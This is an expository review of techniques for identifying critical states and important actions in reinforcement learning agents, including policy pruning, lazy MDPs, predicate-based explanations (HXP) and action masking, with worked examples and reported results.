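Suppose an episode has 100 steps at which a mistake would be disastrous, and a score identifies only ten of them. If a researcher changes the agent's actions at the ten highest-scoring steps, the return will collapse and the score will look excellent, because the test doesn't cover the 90 steps the score missed. The test would, however, expose *false positives*, since changing the agent's actions at harmless steps wouldn't reduce the return.

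When people use the score to decide when to supervise the agent, missing an important moment is worse than flagging an unimportant one, because nobody is watching when the agent needs help. Finding these misses requires measuring the importance of low-scoring moments without relying on the score, so Grushin and colleagues estimated true criticality at randomly chosen steps as well as high-scoring ones.

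The safety margins allow for false negatives. If many moments with a low proxy score turn out to matter, the 95% level rises and the margin shrinks for every moment with that score, including the safe ones. With a poor enough proxy, the agent would seem to need supervision nearly all the time.

### Finding important decisions the way programmers find bugs

Pouget and colleagues replace the agent's choices with a default action in many states during the same run. They borrowed the idea from *fault localisation*, a technique for finding the line of code that causes a bug. Programmers run the software on many tests and record which lines ran in each test and whether the test passed. A line that runs more often in failed tests than in passed ones probably contains the bug.

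Pouget and colleagues look at states instead of lines of code. They first define success, such as a reward of at least 0.8 in a grid maze, and then run the agent many times (5,000 in the maze and in pole balancing, 1,000 in each Atari game). Whenever the agent reaches a new state, there is a 20% chance (40% in pole balancing) that it will use the default action in that state for the rest of the run. They then record whether each run succeeded.

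They tried four formulas for turning the counts into a score. One of them, *Tarantula*, normally measures how strongly a line of code goes with failure. Turned round to measure how strongly a decision goes with success, it is

score = P / (P + F)

where P is the share of successful runs through the state in which the agent kept its own action, and F is the same share among failed runs. A score of 0.5 means that keeping the agent's action made no difference.

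Suppose 1,000 runs pass through each of states X and Y, the default is action 2, and the agent uses it in a fifth of the runs. If the results match the action values exactly, the counts are:

| State | Own action, success | Own action, failure | Default, success | Default, failure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 720 | 80 | 170 | 30 | 0.53 |
| Y | 720 | 80 | 60 | 140 | 0.72 |

In Y, the agent kept its own action in 92% of the successful runs but only 36% of the failed ones, so the decision there gets the higher score.

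Each run provides information about every state the agent passes through, so the method needs fairly little computation. Computing a ranking took between 10 and 35 minutes per environment. However, the counts describe an agent that also uses the default in many other states. A decision may matter more or less to the original agent, which would make better choices later in the run. The ranking also depends on how success is defined. If a run counts as a success once it reaches a certain reward, actions needed only to exceed that reward will look unimportant.

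In large environments, the agent may also never see exactly the same screen twice. Pouget and colleagues therefore shrank the Atari screens to 18 × 14 greyscale pixels and treated any that then looked the same as one state.

### How much of a policy can go

To test their ranking, Pouget and colleagues built *pruned policies*, which keep the agent's own actions in the top-ranked states and repeat the previous action, the default, everywhere else. They kept more and more states until the agent recovered 90% of its original reward, which for Atari games they measured from the score of a random player. The table gives the share of states they had to keep and how often the pruned agent then used its own policy. It also includes pruned policies based on a random ranking for comparison.

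| Environment | States kept, for 90% of reward | Steps using the policy, for 90% | Same, with random ranking | Steps using the policy, for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 31% | 22% | 69% | 13% |
| Krull | 75% | 35% | 98% | 20% |
| Pong | 21% | 42% | 78% | 33% |
| Breakout | 10% | 54% | 99% | 54% |
| James Bond | 30% | 59% | 67% | 28% |
| Grid maze | 49% | 76% | 98% | 49% |
| Battle Zone | 30% | 84% | 84% | 76% |
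| Qbert | 40% | 84% | 100% | 78% |
| Hero | 48% | 86% | 96% | 45% |
| Berzerk | 47% | 88% | 100% | 74% |
| Ice Hockey | 65% | 91% | Not reached | 66% |
| Seaquest | 48% | 92% | 91% | 55% |
| Assault | 45% | 93% | 100% | 57% |
| Space Invaders | 30% | 93% | 100% | 63% |
| Phoenix | 30% | 97% | 92% | 50% |
| Demon Attack | 20% | 98% | 99% | 95% |
| Atlantis | 50% | 99% | 100% | 87% |
| River Raid | 95% | 99% | 100% | 82% |
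| Star Gunner | 40% | 99% | 100% | 71% |
| Bank Heist | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached | 62% |
| Yars' Revenge | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached | 65% |
| Road Runner | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached | 77% |
| Chopper Command | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached | 80% |
| Alien | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| Boxing | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

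The share of states makes the pruned policies look simpler than they are. In Demon Attack, Pouget and colleagues had to keep the agent's policy in only 20% of the states, but the agent spent so much time in those states that it used its own policy in 98% of its steps. The agent recovered 90% of its reward while using the default most of the time only in pole balancing, Krull and Pong. In Battle Zone, Seaquest and Phoenix, a random ranking did as well as the new method or slightly better by this measure. The comparison also favours the new method a little, because the researchers took the best result from their four formulas at each point.

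Some of the failures come from states that the agent never visited during the ranking, where a pruned agent uses the default. In Boxing, these made up 75% of the states the pruned agent visited, so it recovered only 30% of its reward. Better descriptions of the game can help. When Pouget and colleagues described Breakout by the positions of the ball and paddle instead of a shrunken screen, the agent needed its own policy in 41% of steps, down from 54%.

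They also used the ranking to compare a good pole-balancing agent with one whose training they had stopped early. The two agents chose the same action in about 64% of all states, but in 80% of the states ranked in the top tenth. In this task, at least, the agent seems to have learned the most important decisions first.

McNamee and Chockler (2021), in *Causal policy ranking*, used a more direct method, replacing one action at a time with a random one and measuring the average change in reward. This is almost the same as true criticality with n = 1. In 20 grid environments with lava to avoid, pruned policies based on this ranking did about as well as those based on fault localisation. The direct score is easier to interpret because it is an amount of reward, but the preliminary results don't suggest that it produces a better ranking.

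### Agents that pay to act

A pruned policy replaces some of an agent's actions with defaults that the agent never learned to handle. *Lazy-MDPs* (Jacq, Ferret et al., 2022) trains the agent with the default from the start. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task.) The agent gets an extra "lazy" action, which lets a default policy choose what to do. Every other action carries a fixed penalty η, so the agent learns to act for itself only when the benefit outweighs the penalty.

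The best strategy is to take control whenever the *lazy-gap* is larger than η:

G(s) = max Q(s,a) − Σ d(a|s) Q(s,a)

Here d(a|s) is the probability that the default policy takes action a in state s. If the default policy picks actions at random and later costs are ignored, this is again the best action's value minus the average (0.24 in X and 0.45 in Y). The agent would take control in both states at a cost of 0.1, only in Y at 0.3, and in neither at 0.5. The cost therefore acts as a threshold, and the critical states are those where the agent takes control.

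The Q-values differ from those of an ordinary agent, however, because they include the penalty for taking control later and the effects of leaving other decisions to the default. Jacq and colleagues illustrate the difference with a maze where the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a treasure. The lazy-gap picked out the steps where the agent took the key, passed through a door or reached the treasure. The action gap was similar all along the best path, and best minus worst mostly reflected how close the agent was to the treasure.

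In Atari games, the agents took control at plausible moments. With random actions as the default, the Breakout agent acted for itself just before the ball reached the paddle, and the Bowling agent did so only when aiming. These sequences are examples the researchers selected, not a systematic test.

The scores are stronger evidence. In Gravitar, an agent that took control in fewer than 10% of steps scored almost as high as a standard agent. In Zaxxon, an agent reached 80% of the standard score while taking control in less than 30% of steps. Some agents did better than the standard one, perhaps because random actions helped them explore during training. In Frostbite, a lazy agent scored twice as high as the standard one. Each result is an average of only three training runs.

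These agents seem to need far fewer of their own decisions than most of the pruned Atari policies did, though the games and experimental conditions differ. One likely reason is that a lazy agent can learn to stay in places where random actions are safe. This adaptation also limits what we can learn about an existing agent, because the method produces a new policy, which may take control at moments that didn't matter to the old one.

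### The ranking depends on the replacement

The choice of replacement can decide which of two states looks more important. In X and Y, the agent's chance of success falls by these amounts:

| Replacement for action 1 | Loss in X | Loss in Y |
|---|---|---|
| Action 2 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Action 3 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Action 4 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Random action | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Repeat the previous action, if that was also action 1 | 0 | 0 |

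The last row shows a weakness of "repeat the previous action". In the grid maze, Pouget and colleagues found that states where the agent had to turn scored higher than states where it walked straight. Those scores make sense in an empty room, but an agent also walks straight when it crosses a narrow bridge. This default would give every step on the bridge a low score, even though a step to either side would be fatal. Random replacements would give those steps a high score.

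A fixed default action can also skew estimates of importance towards one side. Pouget and colleagues point out that if the default in pole balancing were "move right", states with the pole leaning left would seem more important than states with it leaning right, because moving right would make a left-leaning pole fall. The task is symmetrical, so this difference would come entirely from the default.

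They repeated their experiments with random actions as the default and concluded that the choice made no difference to their overall findings. In most games the change was small, but in some it was large. To recover 90% of its reward in Pong, the agent had to use its own policy in 96% of steps instead of 42%. In pole balancing the figure rose from 22% to 61%, while in Phoenix it fell from 97% to 71%. In Berzerk, Qbert and River Raid, the pruned agents no longer reached 90% of their reward. So whether most of an agent's decisions are unimportant may depend on the default.

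A sensible default is what would happen without the agent's decision. For a car, Pouget and colleagues suggest "continue driving forwards" and checking whether the car crashes. For an agent meant to improve on an older controller, Jacq and colleagues suggest that controller as the default, so that the agent takes control where the older one is noticeably worse.

None of these replacements is realistic for a robot that makes small errors. A trained robot arm is unlikely to swing in a random direction, but it may well close its gripper slightly too far to the left. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, therefore score a state by the worst small change to the action. They study robots that learn by copying demonstrations from humans or other experts, and train a second network to make the robot fail by nudging its movements. The score is the increase in the estimated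 risk of failure when this network adds its nudge to the expert's action.

The ranking also depends on how large a change to the action is allowed. If a small change in X could turn action 1 only into action 2, the score there would be 0.05. If it could also turn action 1 into action 4, the score would be 0.80, which is higher than in Y. Ciftci and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.2 in one set of tasks and 0.005 in another, on a scale from −1 to 1.

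In a task where a robot picks up a hammer and drives in a nail, Ciftci and colleagues' score was highest just before the grasp, while the gripper was lining up with the handle. The best action value minus the average and the variance of the action values both peaked later, when the robot was in contact with objects. Both measures compare actions from the robot's whole range, most of which it would never take by mistake. This comparison comes from a single demonstration, but Ciftci and colleagues also used their scores in training, to choose demonstrations or to give more weight to critical states. The robots then succeeded more often than with standard training or with the other importance scores.

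## How much an action changes the chance of a chosen outcome

Most of the scores so far measure importance by reward, which may leave out what a person wants to know. In Frozen Lake, a standard test problem, an agent crosses a grid of slippery ice with holes and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Falling into a hole earns 0, the same as an ordinary step. Someone who wants to know which action put the agent at risk of falling needs a score that measures how much each action changes the chance of falling.

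Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr (2023), in *Predicate-based explanation of a Reinforcement Learning agent via action importance evaluation*, proposed a method called *History eXplanation based on Predicates* (HXP). The user supplies a recorded run, or *history*, and specifies any outcome as a *predicate*, a yes-or-no property of a state, such as "the agent is in a hole". HXP scores each action in the history by how much it changed the probability of that outcome, and shows the user the actions with the highest scores.

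### Computing the score

To score an action a that the agent took in state s, HXP goes through these steps:

1. Take action a and list every state it could lead to, with the probability of each.
2. From each of these states, take the action the policy chooses and again list every possible result. Do this for k steps, multiplying the probabilities along each path.
3. Add up the probabilities of the final states in which the predicate holds. The total is the action's *utility*, u(a).
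4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 for every other action available in s, and subtract the average of their utilities from u(a).

With n available actions, the score is

score(s,a) = u(a) − (1/(n − 1)) Σ u(a′)

where the sum covers every available action except a.

The policy has to be deterministic, meaning that it always picks the same action in the same state. Gross (2026) explains in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* that fixing the policy leaves no choices, so the task becomes a Markov chain, in which the current state determines the probabilities of the next one. The utility is therefore an ordinary probability that depends only on the environment, the policy and the first action.

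Only the states at the end of the k steps count. If falling into a hole ends the episode, the step at which the agent falls doesn't matter, because it will still be in the hole at the end. But if the predicate is "the agent is in the top left corner", a path that visits the corner but ends elsewhere adds nothing to the utility. By default, Saulières and colleagues set k to the length of the history for every action in it, so the score for the last action covers several steps beyond the end of the history.

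A score of 1 means the outcome is certain after this action and impossible after any of the others. A score of −1 means the outcome is impossible after this action and certain after each of the others. A score of 0 means the outcome is as likely after this action as it is on average after the others.

An action can score 0 even when the choice is important. Suppose an action leads to the goal half the time, one alternative always leads to it, and another never does. The action's score is 0.5 − (1 + 0)/2 = 0, although choosing either alternative would have made the outcome certain.

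### The link to action values

HXP's score is closely related to the best action value minus the average. Suppose the agent's only reward is 1 if the predicate holds after the k steps, with no discount. The expected return is then the probability that the predicate holds, so u(a) is the action value Q(s,a).

Let M be the plain average of all n action values. The values of the other actions add up to nM − Q(s,a), so the score is

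Q(s,a) − (nM − Q(s,a))/(n − 1) = (n/(n − 1)) × (Q(s,a) − M)

In X, the action taken is 0.2375 better than the average. Multiplying by 4/3 gives 0.32. In Y, the difference is 0.45 and the score is 0.60. These are the scores of all the actions in the two states:

| State | Action 1 (taken) | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.18 | −0.75 |
| Y | 0.60 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

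HXP measures action importance, so an agent that mistakenly took action 4 in X would get a score of −0.75 instead of the 0.32 for action 1. The scores in a state always add up to zero. They change sign if the user asks about the opposite outcome, so action 1 in X scores 0.32 for success and −0.32 for failure.

The factor n/(n − 1) matters when some states have more available actions than others. Suppose the agent's action succeeds 90% of the time and every alternative 30% of the time, as in Y. The best action value minus the average is 0.30 with two available actions, 0.45 with four and 0.59 with 100. HXP gives 0.60 in all three cases because it leaves the agent's action out of the average.

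One terrible alternative still raises the score a lot. Without action 4, the score in X would be 0.075 instead of 0.32. A user who sees only the score can't tell whether the agent chose well among reasonable options or only avoided a terrible one.

If an agent's reward depends only on the chosen outcome and the agent has learned accurate action values, a researcher could use those values to compute nearly the same scores with almost no extra computation. HXP is more useful when the agent has no such values, when they may be wrong, or when the chosen outcome does not affect the reward.

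### A lucky escape on the ice

On the frozen lake, the agent moves in the direction it chooses 60% of the time. It slips to each side 20% of the time, and it never moves backwards. Saulières and colleagues trained an agent on a grid of 100 cells, recorded five of its actions and scored them for the predicate "the agent is in a hole". Counting from step 0, the scores were:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
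|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.323 | 0.315 | −0.262 | −0.294 | −0.119 |

Four of the five actions made a fall less likely than the alternatives would have on average. At step 1, however, the agent tried to move left into a hole, so it had at least a 60% chance of falling in. It slipped sideways and missed.

The action still gets the highest score, because HXP measures the risk at the moment of choosing, not what actually happened.

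The score of 0.315 is lower than the 60% chance of falling because the other three actions can also lead to a hole. If moving left led to a hole at least 60% of the time, the others must have done so at least 28% of the time on average. Moving up or down carries a 20% risk of slipping left into the same hole, and the agent may meet other holes within the next few steps.

A positive score for a bad outcome is a reason to look at an action more closely, but it doesn't prove that the action was a mistake, since the best route to the goal may run past a hole. A developer can also score the action for the predicate "the agent has reached the goal". If that score is positive too, the action may have been worth the risk.

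### Other outcomes, other important actions

The choice of predicate can change which action ranks first, as in Saulières and colleagues' second test problem, Drone Coverage. Four drones fly over a windy grid with trees, and each tries to find a position where the nine-cell square around it contains no tree or other drone.

In one history, the user asks which of the yellow drone's moves helped it earn the maximum reward. Its first move scores −0.34 because it brings the drone closer to the red one. The second scores 0.48. It is risky, but no other move at that point starts to take the yellow drone away from the red one. The remaining three score 0.11 or less.

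In another history, the predicate is that each drone is in a different quarter of the map, a condition that is not part of the reward. The blue drone's first move scores 0.82 and the rest score 0.03 or less. Blue shared a quarter with green before that move and had one to itself afterwards.

The third problem was Connect4, a board game in which two players drop tokens into seven columns and try to line up four. In a game that the agent lost, its five moves scored −0.05, −0.08, −0.05, 0.23 and 0.26 for the outcome "the agent has lost". The last two moves gave the opponent a chance to win.

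In a board game, the transitions are the opponent's replies. Saulières and colleagues point out that nobody knows how likely an average player is to make each reply, so the scores depend on the opponent the researcher assumes. For example, a careless move may be harmless against a beginner but lose the game against an expert.

### Why exact scores can be out of reach

The number of possible paths grows quickly with k. With three possible results per step, as on the frozen lake, there are 243 paths over five steps and about 3.5 billion over twenty.

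Saulières and colleagues prove that computing the HXP score exactly is *#W[1]-hard*, which means that a fast method for doing so would also give a fast method for counting *cliques*. A clique is a group of points in a network that are all directly linked to each other. The number of groups to check grows rapidly with group size. A network of 100 points has about 75 million groups of five and 17 trillion groups of ten.

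The proof turns counting cliques, which are groups whose members all know each other, into computing a probability for an agent. Suppose an agent starts with Ann, one of five guests at a party, and then visits two others at random. The predicate is "all the guests visited know each other". The agent is equally likely to visit any of six pairs, so if the predicate has a probability of 1/3, exactly two of the six groups are cliques. Anyone who can compute the probability can therefore count the cliques, and the same argument works for a party and a group of any size.

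This kind of hardness depends on the conjecture that the running time of any algorithm for counting cliques grows very steeply as the cliques get larger.

The proof is also about the worst case, and some environments are much easier. The agent on the frozen lake can only be in one of 100 cells, so a program can store one probability per cell and update all of them at each step, however many paths lead to the same cell. The party is harder because the state includes the set of guests already visited, and there are a huge number of possible sets.

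The proof also does not rule out good estimates. A researcher could run rollouts for each action and count how often the predicate holds at the end. With about 10,000 rollouts per action, each utility would be within 0.01 of its true value with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of possible paths. Saulières later suggested that researchers in this field pay more attention to statistical model checking, which similarly uses samples to check whether a system has a given property.

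### Leaving out unlikely paths

Saulières and colleagues instead reduced the number of paths. Their approximation follows every possible transition at first, but assumes the most likely outcome for each of the last n transitions. On the frozen lake, this means the agent doesn't slip during those steps. Fixing the last three of five transitions leaves only 9 of the 243 paths. Fixing all five would leave a single path, which the researchers considered too little information.

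They tested the approximation on 1,000 five-step histories for each predicate. In every history, the predicate was true at the end. To compare the approximate scores with the exact ones, they used

similarity = 1 − d/(2√k)

where d is the straight-line distance between the two lists of k scores. The similarity is 1 if the lists are identical, and 0 if every score is 1 in one list and −1 in the other. The averages in this table come from *Predicate-based explanation of Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a shorter paper by the same three researchers:

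| Last transitions fixed | Frozen Lake | Drone Coverage | Connect4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact) | 0.006 s | 27.94 s | 21.51 s |
| 1 | 0.992 in 0.005 s | 0.992 in 18.95 s | 0.995 in 20.49 s |
| 2 | 0.983 in 0.003 s | 0.982 in 7.69 s | 0.979 in 6.51 s |
| 3 | 0.971 in 0.002 s | 0.976 in 2.63 s | 0.955 in 1.58 s |
| 4 | 0.954 in 0.001 s | 0.964 in 0.81 s | 0.918 in 0.33 s |

Fixing four transitions made the computation about 34 times faster for the drones and 65 times faster for Connect4. Fixing only one saved little time in Connect4, because finding the opponent's most likely reply requires running the opponent's neural network. In the lost game described above, fixing one transition took longer than the exact calculation (7.5 seconds instead of 6.7).

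The drone scores in the "exact" row are exact only for a simplified problem. To keep the calculation manageable, Saulières and colleagues let the wind vary for the drone they were studying but assumed it always pushed the other three to the right, the wind's most likely direction.

Even a poor approximation gets a high similarity, because most importance scores are far from 1 and −1. In the lost Connect4 game, fixing four transitions gave scores of −0.17, −0.07, 0.10, 0.50 and 0.39. Their similarity to the exact scores is 0.92, but a list of five zeros would have the same similarity. The approximation also gave the fourth move the highest score, although the fifth move has the highest exact score.

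A more useful check is whether both versions pick the same top action, since that is what the user sees. They agreed in 87% of histories in Frozen Lake, 88% in Drone Coverage and 76% in Connect4, compared with 20% for a random choice among five actions. These figures are averages over all four levels of approximation, so they don't show how reliable the fastest one is. Some disagreements are harmless. For example, the last two moves of the lost Connect4 game had exact scores of 0.23 and 0.26, and a user would want to look at both.

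All of these histories were short, but approximation is most needed for long ones. To keep the running time reasonable in a longer history, a researcher has to fix more transitions, which makes the scores less accurate. With five free transitions in a 20-step history, the researcher would be assuming that the last 15 steps go as expected.

### Working back from the end

*Backward Explanations via Redefinition of Predicates* (Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr, 2024) explains longer histories by splitting them into short windows and working backwards. This variant, Backward-HXP, computes exact scores within each window. When it finds an important action, it turns the state before that action into a new, nearer goal.

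Their example is the end of Bob's day. He works, shops, watches TV, naps, eats, waters the plants and reads. At the end, he isn't hungry, and the user wants to know which of his actions were important for that. With windows of four actions, the method works as follows:

1. Score the last four actions (nap, eat, water the plants, read) for the predicate "Bob is not hungry". Eating gets the highest score.
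2. Look at Bob's state just before he ate. He was hungry and his fridge was full. He wasn't happy or tired, and his car didn't have a full tank.
3. Find out which of these facts were enough to make the outcome at least as likely as it was then. Here they are that Bob was hungry and that his fridge was full, so the new predicate is "Bob is hungry and has a full fridge".
4. Score the four actions before the meal (work, shop, watch TV, nap) for the new predicate. Shopping gets the highest score.

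The explanation is that Bob isn't hungry because he went shopping and then ate. The method continues until it has examined every action, or until the latest important action was taken in a state from which the predicate had no chance of coming true.

Short windows save a lot of computation. With three possible results per step, there are 531,441 paths over 12 steps but only 81 over a four-step window.

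Step 3 needs a precise rule for which facts are sufficient. Bob's state has five yes-or-no features, so fixing "hungry" and "full fridge" leaves eight combinations of the other three. The method counts how many of the eight make the outcome at least as likely as it was in Bob's actual state. If that share reaches a chosen threshold, the two facts are sufficient. In Bob's case the threshold is 100%, so all eight combinations have to pass. Saulières and colleagues found that a 100% threshold often made the new predicates too specific, and that a lower threshold gave shorter ones. But a shorter predicate may include some states from which the outcome is less likely.

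### The cost of finding sub-goals

Several sets of facts may be sufficient, and the full version of the method joins them all with "or", which can make the resulting predicate enormous. Suppose an agent is one action away from its goal whenever at least 10 of 20 switches are on, and all 20 are currently on. Any 10 switches are then sufficient, and there are 184,756 ways to choose them. With 40 switches, all on, of which at least 20 must be on, there are about 138 billion ways.

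Saulières and colleagues therefore look for only one set. They start with all the features of the state and try removing them one at a time, putting a feature back if the rest are no longer sufficient. The new predicate can depend on the order in which they try the features. With the 20 switches, one order might leave the first ten and another the last ten, so the user would see a different explanation depending on the order.

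Finding even one set is provably a hard counting problem. Each attempt to remove a feature requires counting how many combinations of the free features pass. Thirty free yes-or-no features have about a billion combinations, and checking each one requires computing a utility. Backward-HXP's computation time therefore grows with the number of features instead of the length of the history. It is best suited to long histories whose states have few features.

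The researchers tested the method on three problems. In one example, the agent wins a game of Connect4 in 12 moves, and the method picks out four of them and gives a new predicate for each. In principle, the method could label every action important if the last action in each window always ranked first. This didn't happen in their experiments, and they conclude that the method can summarise long histories.

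A chain of sub-goals can still be misleading. Suppose Bob would have ordered a takeaway if his fridge had been empty. Shopping then helped fill the fridge but had little effect on whether he ended the day hungry. Ordinary HXP, with a horizon long enough to include the meal, would give shopping a low score. Backward-HXP scores shopping only by how much it helped fill the fridge, so shopping would still appear in the explanation.

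The method can also miss important actions. After picking the highest-scoring action in a window, it considers only earlier actions. If two actions in the same window both mattered and the earlier one scored slightly higher, the user would never see the later one.

### When the probabilities are unknown

Both versions of HXP require the probability of every transition. A researcher can get these probabilities from the rules of a game if the rules are known, but would have to estimate them for a robot in a kitchen. If the estimates understate how often the robot drops things, the score for "the cup is broken" will be wrong even if the calculation is exact.

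The restriction to deterministic policies is less serious in theory because, as Gross notes, some deterministic policy always achieves the highest possible probability of reaching a given set of states. But many trained agents choose at random among several actions. The formula would still work for them if it also averaged over the policy's choices, though with four actions and three possible results for each, the number of paths to calculate over five steps would rise from 243 to as many as 249,000.

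Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, avoid both restrictions by learning the probabilities of future events from experience. For a given state and action, their method estimates how likely an event is one step later, two steps later and so on, up to a chosen limit. It works for policies that choose at random and doesn't need the transition probabilities.

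The method builds longer forecasts from shorter ones. The chance that the agent will be in a hole five steps from now is the average, over everything that could happen next, of the chance that it will be in a hole four steps after that. The method adjusts its estimate using each recorded step as one example of what could happen next. Ruggeri and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the correct values when the method stores them in a table with a separate entry for each state and action.

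They use the forecasts to compare two actions, such as the one the agent took and one the user expected. A researcher could also subtract the average forecast for the other available actions from an action's own forecast. This would estimate HXP's score at every horizon up to the limit, which would add information about timing. With a horizon of five steps, HXP gives the same score to an action that leads into a hole immediately and one that leads there four steps later, provided the probabilities are the same.

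A forecast learned from experience is less reliable for actions the agent has rarely tried, and the average in HXP's score includes actions that a well-trained agent almost never takes. If the agent has rarely stepped towards a hole, there will be little data on what happens when it does, and the researcher may have to make the agent try such actions.

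## Taking an action off the list of options

HXP compares an action with the average of the alternatives, including some that a competent agent would never choose. A researcher can instead make the action unavailable and see what the agent does without it. The action's importance is then how much worse the agent performs when it can't take that action.

The usual way to remove an action is with an *action mask*, a filter that makes chosen actions impossible to take. If the agent would have taken the removed action with probability p, the mask sets that probability to zero and divides every other probability by 1 − p, so that they add up to 1 again. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) describes masks as standard in robotic assembly and strategy games, where they stop agents from trying actions that can't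 work in the current state.

The cost of losing an action depends on how long it is unavailable and whether the agent can adapt. Suppose a driver always takes the motorway and leaves it at the exit for home. Over the whole trip, losing the action "take the exit" might cost:

| Removal | What the driver does | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| For one step | Finds this exit closed and takes the next one | 15 minutes |
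| Everywhere, policy unchanged | Finds every exit closed and stays on the motorway | Never gets home |
| Everywhere, agent retrained | Learns to avoid the motorway and uses local roads | 12 minutes |

The retrained driver loses less time than the one who meets a single closed exit, because they know about the closures before setting off.

### Losing an option for one step

When the best action is removed, an agent that always takes the best available action loses the difference in value between it and the next-best one, which is 0.05 in X and 0.60 in Y. The agent loses nothing when any other action is removed. The score is negative when the removal prevents a mistake, such as taking action 4 in X.

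Agents that choose by probability already take other actions some of the time. Let R be the average value of those other actions, weighted by how often the agent takes them. Before the removal, the state value is

V(s) = p × Q(s,a) + (1 − p) × R

After the removal it is R, because the mask keeps the proportions between the other actions. The loss is therefore

V(s) − R = p × (Q(s,a) − R)

The first equation also implies that Q(s,a) − V(s) = (1 − p) × (Q(s,a) − R). Combining the two gives

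loss = p/(1 − p) × (Q(s,a) − V(s))

This is the action's advantage multiplied by the odds that the agent takes it.

Suppose an agent in Y takes action 1 with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The state value is 0.72 and the advantage of action 1 is 0.18, so the loss is 0.7/0.3 × 0.18 = 0.42. Calculating the loss directly gives the same result, since without action 1 the agent succeeds with probability 0.30, which is 0.42 less than 0.72. The loss is smaller than the gap of 0.60 because the agent was already taking worse actions 30% of the time.

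A terrible action hardly affects this score if the agent almost never takes it. With the probabilities used earlier to compute the entropy in X, removing action 1 lowers the chance of success by 0.035, while removing action 4 raises it by only about 0.0001.

However, an action can also be rare because the agent hasn't learned to use it. Zabounidis and colleagues trained agents on Craftax, a game with 43 actions, including going down a staircase. Most of the time there is no staircase nearby, so training without a mask teaches the agent to avoid this action. The network uses many of the same parameters in every state, so the agent learns to avoid the action at staircases too. The probability of going down at a staircase fell from about 2.3% to less than 0.01% within 50 million frames. Removing the action from such an agent would barely affect its performance, even though it can't reach the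 deeper floors without it.

The formula also fails when an agent always takes the same action, because the other actions then have zero probability and can't be scaled up. The researcher has to give the agent another way to choose, such as using its action values.

### How much the choice itself changes

A removal can change what an agent does without changing how well it does. A common measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities is the *KL divergence*:

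D(new, old) = Σ new(b) × ln(new(b)/old(b))

where the sum covers every action b that the new policy can take. A mask divides each of these actions' probabilities by 1 − p, so every ratio is 1/(1 − p) and the result is

D = −ln(1 − p)

For the agent in Y that takes action 1 with probability 0.7, this is −ln 0.3 = 1.20. It would still be 1.20 if all four actions were equally good, as long as the agent's probabilities didn't change. Plain masking therefore gives no information about the agent's choice beyond p.

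Retraining can reveal more, because the agent may change how it chooses among the remaining actions. Suppose the retrained agent learns to use action 2 well, and now takes it 90% of the time and the other two 5% each. The divergence from the original policy is 1.91, of which 1.20 comes from losing action 1 and 0.70 from what the agent learned afterwards (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding).

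The divergence depends on the order of the two policies. From old to new, it is infinite because the old policy sometimes takes an action that the new one never takes. Zabounidis and colleagues avoid infinite values with a softer mask that leaves the removed actions with a tiny probability.

They used the resulting differences to train a network that predicts which actions are possible, giving more weight to errors that would change the agent's behaviour more. On Craftax, one type of agent scored 43.2 with masks predicted this way, and 21.2 when the training ignored the effect on behaviour. An agent trained with perfect masks, but without learning to predict them, scored 45.6 with the masks and −0.9 without them, because it had never learned to avoid the actions they ruled out. A policy trained with one list of actions may therefore not show how well an agent would do with another.

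### Replacing an action everywhere

If the policy stays the same, the researcher has to specify what the agent does instead of the removed action. *COOL-MC* (2026) does this for an agent that maintains three bridges over 20 years, using a tool of the same name that combines trained agents with a model checker. Each year, the agent chooses no work, a minor repair, a major repair or a full replacement for each bridge. These cost 0, 1, 2 and 4 units from a budget of 10, which refills every four years. Wherever the agent chooses a particular kind of work, the tool substitutes another, then calculates the exact probabilities of the outcomes in the model.

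Turning every minor repair into a major one raised the chance of ever using up the budget from about 1 in 850,000 to 1 in 45,000. The study gives no failure probability for this change, so it is unclear whether the extra spending made the bridges safer. It could have made them less safe, because the simulator skips all work in a year when the chosen repairs cost more than the remaining budget.

Turning every full replacement into a major repair left the chance that a bridge fails at 3.55%. *COOL-MC* concludes that full replacement is completely unnecessary, but this result applies only to this agent, and a better one might need the option. The best possible policy has a failure probability of zero, so this agent was far from perfect and may have been replacing bridges at the wrong times.

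The apparent effect of removing an action also depends on which outcome is measured. A related study of a blood bank, also called *COOL-MC* (2026), suggests replacing orders of 14 units of platelets with orders of 6, then checking the risks of both running out and overfilling the store. Smaller orders could easily increase one risk while reducing the other.

### Letting the agent plan again

When the agent can adapt, the drop in return from removing an action is the return of the best policy with the full list of actions minus the return of the best policy without that action. This drop can't be negative, since an agent with the full list can always ignore the extra action. In practice, training doesn't always find the best policy, and two runs with the same list may end with different results. A researcher therefore needs several runs with each list to tell a small drop from chance variation.

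Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, build the mask into the task. An agent that picks a masked action enters a state that it can't leave and where it earns nothing. This works in their setting because all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so earning nothing is the worst outcome. It would fail for the driver, who gets −1 for every minute on the road. Picking a masked action would end the penalties, so it would be the best choice.

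In a small enough model, a model checker can find the best policy without any training. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) analyses ICU-Sepsis, a simplified model of intensive care based on about 17,000 patient records. Its 25 actions combine five doses of intravenous fluids with five doses of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Patient survival is 87.5% under the best possible policy and 63.3% under the worst.

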